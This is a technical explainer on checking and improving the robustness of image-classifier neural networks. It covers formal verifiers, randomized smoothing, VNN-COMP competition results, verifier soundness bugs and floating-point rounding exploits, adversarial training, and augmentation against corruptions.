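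NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, computes the set of outputs a network can reach. It represents sets as "stars", each made up of a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far each direction may extend. In the competition, it first runs random simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation of the output set, then a tighter one, and finally an exact calculation that splits sets where a ReLU changes from zero to positive. NNV also has a statistical method for larger networks, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The same group has released n2v, a Python successor that works with PyTorch.

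### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's weights. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot quickly overturn a large majority. The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

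Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower limit on the probability that the original model gives the top label to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of 0.64 from the original input.

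The formula is easiest to understand for a model whose classes meet at a straight boundary. If the input lies at distance d from that boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other shape of boundary with the same p gives a distance at least as large, so the formula never overstates the distance for any model.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the tool estimates it. It uses a small sample to identify the likely top label, then a larger one to calculate a lower limit on that label's probability at a chosen confidence level. This limit stays below 1 even if every noisy copy receives the same label, so large radii require many samples. The following values assume σ = 0.5, 99.9% confidence and the same label for every noisy copy.

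| Samples | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certifying 1,000 images with 10,000 samples each takes ten million runs of the model. The tool abstains if the lower limit is 0.5 or lower. For example, if 520 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit is about 0.47, so the tool abstains because the label may not have a majority. Abstentions count against certified accuracy. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure may certify a wrong radius up to once in every 1,000 attempts on average.

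The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that version and run the model many times on each input. The original model must also recognise very noisy images. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hides much of the picture, so developers usually train the model on noisy images first. More noise can increase the guaranteed radius but tends to reduce accuracy.

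An L2 radius can seem larger than it is. In an image with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.64 allows each value to change by only about 0.00165 if all values change equally, which is less than half a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. It allows larger changes if only a few pixels change. The main advantage of smoothing is that it needs only the model's predictions, so the network's size and design matter only because they affect how much compute it takes to run.

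### The verification competition

The clearest evidence of what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark generally cannot total more than six hours.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" result or a timeout scores zero. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, then add up the benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track, and the others form an extended track.

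Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025, and one withdrew. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 11 teams took part in 2026 with 13 tools.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| Regular instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
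| First place | alpha-beta-CROWN | alpha-beta-CROWN |
| Second place | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| Third place | PyRAT | PyRAT |

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, computes reachable outputs with zonotopes, sets that preserve some of the relationships between neurons' values that intervals lose. In 2026, NeuralSAT came fourth and NNV fifth. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

The 2026 results do not suggest that alpha-beta-CROWN benefited from its team having proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. The tool came first or tied for first on four of those seven and on all 17 others.

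Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 instances and received no penalties in the regular track. This suggests that verification techniques are now documented well enough for an AI system to build a competitive verifier under expert direction. Bak has worked on verifiers for years, so a beginner might not get the same result.

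The penalties can outweigh a high success rate. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in the safeNLP benchmark, but 86 penalties left it with a negative total, which the organisers counted as zero. In 2025, NNV reported 190 proofs on 200 CIFAR-100 images and came first on that benchmark. When the organisers then allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and it fell to last place.

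The success rates do not measure the share of a typical model's inputs that a verifier can settle. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of the regular instances, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, alpha-beta-CROWN's success rate in 2026 falls from 94% to 91%. Other benchmarks leave out images for which simple methods can already prove robustness, which makes them harder than an ordinary test set.

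Teams also tune their tools for each benchmark, so SuperSimple, an entry by Konstantin Kaulen, gives a better idea of what a newcomer could achieve. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branch and bound. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, including 149 of 150 in a malware benchmark. But it received 14 penalties on the artificial problems with known answers, so even a simple verifier needs testing.

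Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. The 2026 results support this. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to involve less tuning and test soundness more rigorously. They also want tools to supply, in the longer term, proofs that another program can check.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

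The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
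| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Results on ACAS Xu show how much verification tools have improved. Checking some of its properties originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per property. The properties cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, not just inputs close to one recorded case. Such broad proofs are practical because the networks have only five inputs.

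VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change, so success on it does not mean that a verifier can handle large changes to any photograph. The cGAN networks are also large, but only five input values can vary.

Vision transformers are image models that use the attention mechanism found in language models. The two in the competition are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet alpha-beta-CROWN left almost 40% of their instances unsolved. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products less well than they approximate a ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN had solved 125 of 200 instances in 2025, so its results on vision transformers did not visibly improve in a year, while its total on CIFAR-100 rose from 129 to 160.

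ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances in a transformer benchmark in 2026. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark's creators removed most images for which an attack could find adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

A standard vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the ones in this test have. If verifiers struggle with these small versions, full robustness proofs for standard transformers and large language models are out of reach for now. In SafeNLP, which concerns text, a language model first turns each sentence into a short list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the tiny classifier that follows. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence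 and its known paraphrases, so a new paraphrase could fall outside it.

Convolutional networks can be hard to certify even when developers train them to make certification easier. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The following results are for two CIFAR-10 networks and an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
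|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The standard network looks more robust, but the wider one has many more undecided images. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so the results don't show which network is better. Across all six networks, 2,994 images timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing.

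The size of the permitted change matters too. In a benchmark on indoor robots, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but the camera could move only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot in a real room moves much further between two frames.

Verifiers can handle some of the ordinary changes discussed earlier if a developer can describe them with a few numbers. Marabou's team did this for handwritten digits by placing a second network in front of the classifier. This second network takes the settings for a slanting effect and produces the slanted image, so the verifier can check a continuous range of slants instead of a few fixed levels. Several tools solved all 72 instances of this problem in 2026. The proof covers only the slants that the second network can produce.

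### Using a verifier on your own model

A developer can follow the same steps for most verifiers:

1. Switch the model to evaluation mode, which turns off training-only behaviour such as dropout, and export it to ONNX. Compare the exported model's outputs with the original's on a few hundred inputs, and check that the verifier supports every operation.
2. Include normalisation in the exported model, or convert the budget to the normalised scale, as for an attack.
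3. Choose the inputs, the norm and the budget. The simplest perturbation set is an L∞ box, which needs only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Clip the limits to the valid range.
4. Write one VNN-LIB file per input with a script. Test the script on a property that is certainly true and one that is certainly false, to catch a forgotten negation.
5. Run an attack first, and send only the surviving inputs to the verifier. In the opening example with 1,000 images, 620 survived. With a limit of 100 seconds each, the verifier would need at most about 17 hours.
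6. Run each counterexample through the original model to confirm it. Report proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases separately.

Competition entries are a convenient starting point because every team must supply scripts that install its tool and run it on a given network file and property file within a time limit. The competition version of Alpha-beta-CROWN is meant only for reproducing results, and its team recommends the main version for other uses. The winning setup ran on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Licences can be an obstacle, since NNV requires MATLAB, NeuralSAT uses Gurobi, and PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research.

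If most cases remain undecided, a longer time limit may help a little, but each additional unstable neuron can double the work. The developer can often make more progress by reducing the perturbation budget, letting fewer inputs vary, replacing unusual operations with ReLU, or using a smaller network. A network can also contain unstable neurons it does not need. The Relusplitter benchmark shows this by rewriting networks to compute exactly the same function but be harder to verify. For a model too large for any of these measures, randomized smoothing may still provide a certificate, if an L2 guarantee is useful and the system can run the model many times for each answer.

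## Does a proof still hold for the model that is deployed?

A verifier's proof can mislead a developer in three ways. A bug in the verifier can produce a false proof. The deployed network may round its numbers, whereas most verifiers analyse a network that computes exactly. Or the proved property may not rule out the failures that matter. Bugs have caused false proofs in leading verifiers. Rounding has also caused false proofs, but researchers have needed specially chosen images or specially built networks to show this at realistic perturbation budgets.

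### Bugs in verifiers

A false proof is hard to notice when no other tool can settle the property, because nobody has a counterexample to show that the proof is wrong. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, get around this by training networks with counterexamples that they planted themselves:

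1. They pick a random input and label, then a random altered version near the edge of the perturbation set, which will be the counterexample.
2. They train the network to mislabel the altered version, but only by a narrow margin.
3. At the same time, they use adversarial training so that the network labels the rest of the set correctly. Each round of training reuses perturbations that PGD found in up to 300 recent rounds. In a test that used only the latest ones, no counterexample stayed hidden.
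4. They attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 starting points, and discard any instance where an attack finds a counterexample.

Many verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof, so the counterexamples have to be hidden from that attack. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks. Any proof a verifier reports for one of these 206 instances is false. The benchmark also contains 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every proof is wrong.

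Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. For alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the table lists separate results for splitting neurons and for splitting inputs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 10 (neurons), 7 (inputs) | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 (neurons), 4 (inputs) | The same two |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | One with the Tanh function, two vision transformers |
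| Marabou 2024 | 0 | None, but it does not support the vision transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it does not support the vision transformers |

The pooling error was in auto_LiRPA, the library that both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer slides a small window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with the Gurobi solver, but have not identified the cause.

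A developer who compared alpha-beta-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have seen them agree on false proofs. A second verifier is a better check if it doesn't share code with the first.

SoundnessBench can also miss subtle bugs, so a verifier that passes could still contain one. When Zhou and colleagues added faults to both verifiers, the benchmark exposed only the large ones. The verifier had to shrink its bounds by at least 26%, or skip at least 38% of the subproblems it created, before it reported a false proof.

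### Why the order of a sum matters

Even a verifier without bugs may analyse a slightly different network from the one that runs. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The result of adding three numbers can therefore depend on the order:

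(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer cannot store 16,777,217, so it rounds the sum back to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. In 64-bit arithmetic, both lines give 1. A neuron may add thousands of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network computed with exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its proofs hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given the network's numerical precision and the orders in which it may add numbers. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, even if it handles its own rounding carefully.

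### Turning rounding into false proofs

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced false proofs for networks they had trained to be robust. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the label, and added tiny random changes to it until rounding changed the label.

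They tried this on 64 images with each of five ways of running the network's convolution layers in PyTorch, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Successes ranged from eight with the most resistant method to 32 with Winograd convolution, a fast method that has larger rounding errors.

CROWN, a looser verifier, was harder to fool because its approximate bounds left a safety margin. It proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still fooled it by building a network for that purpose.

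Szász and colleagues hid a switch in a digit classifier. One neuron computes a sum like the one above, and the network gives wrong answers when the result indicates a particular numerical precision or order of addition. Its accuracy is 98.11% in normal use and 0.11% when the switch is on. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one version failed when it processed images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten, so a developer who tested it only in such batches would have missed the failure.

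They tested eight verifiers on the networks in ten set-ups, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and two versions of CROWN, but not Marabou, NeuralSAT or PyRAT. A set-up passed if it proved none of 100 test images robust. They also ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments.

| What turns the switch on | Environments where it turned on | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen precision | Every run at that precision | 0 of 10 |
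| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In the hardest case, a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right misses the 0 result, however carefully it rounds. The precision failure is more worrying in practice, because a developer can easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit. The hardest switch that depends on the order of addition never turned on in any environment tested.

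### How much does this threaten ordinary networks?

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) claim in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs. The evidence suggests that the problem is smaller for networks not built to deceive.

The best test is in Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, which examines a method that proves robustness from a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads another by 3 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 8 points per unit of L2 distance. A change of 0.3 can then remove at most 2.4 points, so the correct label stays ahead of the other. Murray used a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified, so any false proof had to come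 from rounding in the network.

On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false proofs only for budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual budgets of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search found no ordinary 8-bit image that contradicted a proof for a test image.

Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a huge constant, such as a million, to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The tampered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still reported proofs for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those proofs. The other two tampered networks had 204 and 370 false proofs.

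In a further check on ordinary networks, Manino and colleagues translated competition benchmarks into C programs and tried to reproduce the known failures. In 2 of 208 cases, the failures no longer occurred, so rounding can change a verdict, though it rarely did here.

For a developer who trains a network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, a verifier bug is probably a bigger concern than rounding. This conclusion is tentative because Murray's search could have missed counterexamples, and the certifier leaves more slack than a complete verifier such as MIPVerify. In 16-bit arithmetic, false proofs appeared at budgets of up to 0.009. The risk is greatest when the network comes from someone the developer does not trust, because accuracy tests may show nothing unusual.

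### Making proofs more reliable

A verifier can round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, and allow for rounding errors in the deployed network. Proving robustness for a slightly larger perturbation budget does not replace these steps, because an attacker can make the rounding errors larger than the extra margin. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds hold if the verifier uses exactly the same precision and order of addition as the deployed network.

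Murray bounds the network's rounding error over the whole perturbation set and subtracts that bound from the correct label's lead. The resulting certifier proves nothing about the tampered networks at the usual budgets. Its certified accuracy for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic is as follows.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements before deployment |
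|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Allowing for rounding weakens the results slightly on the first two datasets and substantially on CIFAR-10. In 64-bit arithmetic, it does not weaken them on any of the networks tested. The certifier takes a few milliseconds per image but handles only fully connected ReLU networks. It also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised chips and optimised libraries do not follow. According to Murray, Alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV all assume exact arithmetic.

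A quantized network allows only certain evenly spaced values. Suppose every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is always below 0.004. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, but note that researchers have studied robust training much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones. The developer has to verify the quantized network itself, because quantizing after the proof changes the network.

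A verifier can record the steps of its proof in a certificate that a smaller, separate program checks. For the earlier network that computes the absolute value of x, the certificate would list the cases "x is at least 0" and "x is at most 0" with the bounds for each. The checker would confirm the arithmetic and that no case is missing, without searching for a proof. This guards against bugs in a large verifier, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, existing proof-producing verifiers cannot check the results of most other tools. Certificates also do not solve the rounding problem unless the checker models the deployed arithmetic. The false proofs Murray found came from a certifier that was itself formally verified.

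A developer can verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised version of the network. For example, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A software verifier can detect this error because it follows the program's actual operations.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers averaged 11% correct answers and 3% wrong ones, and were inconclusive on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Almost all the wrong answers were false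 alarms; only PeSCo reported false proofs, ten in total.

The verifiers solved 42% of the programs with a single layer but only 3% of those with reinforcement learning networks, which have a few hundred neurons. Code-level verification is therefore an option mainly for very small networks, such as those on microcontrollers. The benchmark has helped tool developers find errors. After Manino and colleagues released its first version, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none. Progress has been uneven since then. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

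### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong property. Murray's definition of robustness, for example, requires only that the label stay the same, so it has the same weakness as the stability measures for corruptions. Certified accuracy avoids this weakness because it counts only correct answers.

Mistakes in formulas are harder to spot. Manino and colleagues found one in a published mathematical argument, which used this condition to force a number x between 0 and 1 to lie close to one end of that range:

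ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms on the left are 0, so the condition holds even though x is exactly in the middle. When ε is small, it holds for every x from 0 to 1. A verifier would therefore prove the condition for any network whose output lies in that range, and the developer would learn nothing about the network.

Developers can catch such mistakes by running the verifier on a network that is obviously unacceptable, such as one that always gives the same answer. If the verifier proves the property for that network, the property is too weak.

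## How do toolkits harden a model, and what does it cost?

Attacks, corruption tests and verifiers only measure a model's robustness. To improve it, a developer usually has to retrain the model on harder inputs. Adversarial training gives the best measured protection against small worst-case changes, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers clean accuracy. Training on randomly varied images takes much less computation and helps mainly against corruptions. Certified training produces networks that a verifier can check, but it lowers clean accuracy the most.

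### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each training input:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model with weights θ, x is an input with correct label y, S is the set of permitted perturbations and L is the loss. The developer can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack approximates it:

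1. Take a batch of training inputs and their labels.
2. Run PGD against the current model, often for ten steps, to find a damaging perturbation for each input.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Move to the next batch and attack again, because the old perturbations may no longer fool the new weights.

Step 2 takes up most of the training time. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With ten attack steps, each weight update takes eleven forward-backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. The slowdown is slightly less than elevenfold, probably because an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that it takes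 nine times as long as ordinary training, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) puts the figure at ten.

Developers often use fewer attack steps for large images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes ImageNet models trained with three PGD steps for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). This still requires about as many forward-backward passes as 1,200 epochs of standard training.

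### TRADES and cheaper variants

TRADES, a widely used alternative, separates accuracy from stability:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x), f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unchanged input x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ between x and the altered input x′. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy is about 0.11 and the divergence about 0.23. With β = 5, the divergence term is about 1.13, so training mostly pushes the two predictions to agree. A smaller β gives more weight to clean accuracy.

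*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares TRADES with the basic method on 40 pretrained image models. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with model size, but the two were about equal for attention-based models. TRADES also uses more memory because it keeps two forward passes.

The variant that takes the least compute replaces PGD with a single attack step, so each batch needs only two forward-backward passes. RobustBench lists an ImageNet ResNet-50 that Wong and others trained this way, with 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 from Salman and others reaches 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, though other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

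In ART, a developer wraps the model the same way as for an attack, passes the wrapper and an attack to a trainer object, and calls the trainer's `fit` method. A ratio setting determines what share of each batch the trainer replaces with adversarial examples. Developers who want more control can call an attack from Torchattacks or Foolbox inside an ordinary PyTorch training loop.

### What the best models achieve

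The table compares the leading models in RobustBench's published tables with an ordinary model. Robust accuracy is measured under L∞ attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader (WideResNet-94-16) | About 365 million | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
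| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | About 36 million | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet leader (Swin-L) | About 197 million | Probably none | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | About 25 million | None | 76.52% | 0% |

The size of the CIFAR-10 leader is estimated from two smaller networks of the same family, with 267 and 316 million parameters. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* counts only one robust model in 30 that used extra data. The newest entries date from 2024, so these scores may understate what is now possible.

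Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a huge number for 32-by-32-pixel images. They also trained many smaller networks to predict how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors.

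Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some perturbations had changed what the picture seemed to show. This suggests that part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from the test rather than the model.

Scale may help more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous L∞ record by 11.4 percentage points with a large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images. If the previous record was the 59.56% of an earlier Swin-L, the new model would reach about 71%. The new model does not appear in RobustBench's tables.

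Record robust accuracies can also disappear after publication. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to a model after adversarial training. The filter replaces internal values close to their average with that average, which is meant to block small variations that an attacker could exploit. The table compares the paper's reported robust accuracies with those RobustBench lists for the same models.

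| Test | Without the filter | With the filter, as reported | With the filter, on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

According to RobustBench's figures, the filter makes all four models slightly less robust. These figures are probably lower than the original ones because a stronger attack replaced the first evaluation. Amini and colleagues note that the filter passes back no gradient for values near the average, which is a common cause of gradient masking. *VanillaBench* still uses the higher figures, so a developer should check the current RobustBench entry before choosing a model.

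### The loss of clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would achieve with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The following averages include only models for which the accuracy of exactly the same architecture was available.

| Test | Models compared | Average change in clean accuracy |
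|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary model, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model *VanillaBench* found, which is 99.5% accurate. The leader makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on unchanged images as that model. Some robust models also trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not have, so the table may understate the accuracy lost to robustness.

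The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Tsipras and others argue on theoretical grounds that some loss is unavoidable, while other researchers argue that better training could remove it. The evidence so far shows that the loss can shrink, but not whether it can be eliminated.

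Combining two models recovers some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, by Bai and others, mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% accuracy on unchanged images and 41.80% under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single model. However, it has to run two large networks for every input.

### Does the protection carry over to other changes?

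A model trained against one kind of perturbation may meet others in use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests how well such models cope, using 1,440 training configurations on six small image datasets. The study trained every model against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, then measured its accuracy on clean images, under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions. The paper calls all five conditions unseen in training, but only the L1, L2 and corruption tests used a kind of perturbation absent from training.

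Configurations that did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. On two of the six datasets, the best configuration exceeded 80% accuracy in all five conditions. But an individual model can still lose much of its accuracy under a new kind of change.

Adversarially trained models can do much worse in fog than ordinary ones. RobustBench compares four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the most severe artificial fog. The ordinary model gets 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models get between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all corruptions, adversarial training often helps on CIFAR-10, where one large L∞-trained network scores 82.82%, against 73.46% for the ordinary model. On ImageNet's corruptions, however, an L∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09%, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50. A developer mainly concerned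 with bad weather therefore has little reason to start with adversarial training.

### Augmentation for natural corruptions

Random augmentation of the training images doesn't search for the worst case, so it needs no attack steps. AugMix, by Hendrycks and others, sends copies of an image through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing. It averages the results with random weights, then blends that average with the original:

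new image = m × original + (1 − m) × weighted average of the altered copies

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 in the original and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 in three altered copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the copies is 0.44. Mixing that equally with the original (m = 0.5) gives a new pixel of 0.52. Blending produces varied images that still resemble the original. AugMix also adds a term to the loss that penalises the model for giving different predictions on the original and its altered versions.

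Later methods add other sources of variety. NoisyMix combines augmentation with injected noise and training for stable predictions. An earlier approach trains on images whose textures have been replaced with those of paintings, so that the model relies more on shape. RobustBench's results for the same ResNet-50 architecture allow a fair comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
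|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.72% | 39.48% |
| Painted textures and ordinary images | 74.98% | 45.76% |
| AugMix | 77.34% | 49.33% |
| NoisyMix | 76.90% | 53.28% |

AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images by almost 10 points and NoisyMix by almost 14, and neither lowers accuracy on clean images. Architecture can matter just as much, since DeiT-B, a robustly trained vision transformer, scores 67.55%. Augmentation combines well with a mild form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, Kireev and others' small network scored 84.10% with adversarial training alone, 86.60% with AugMix alone (without its consistency term), and 88.53% with both.

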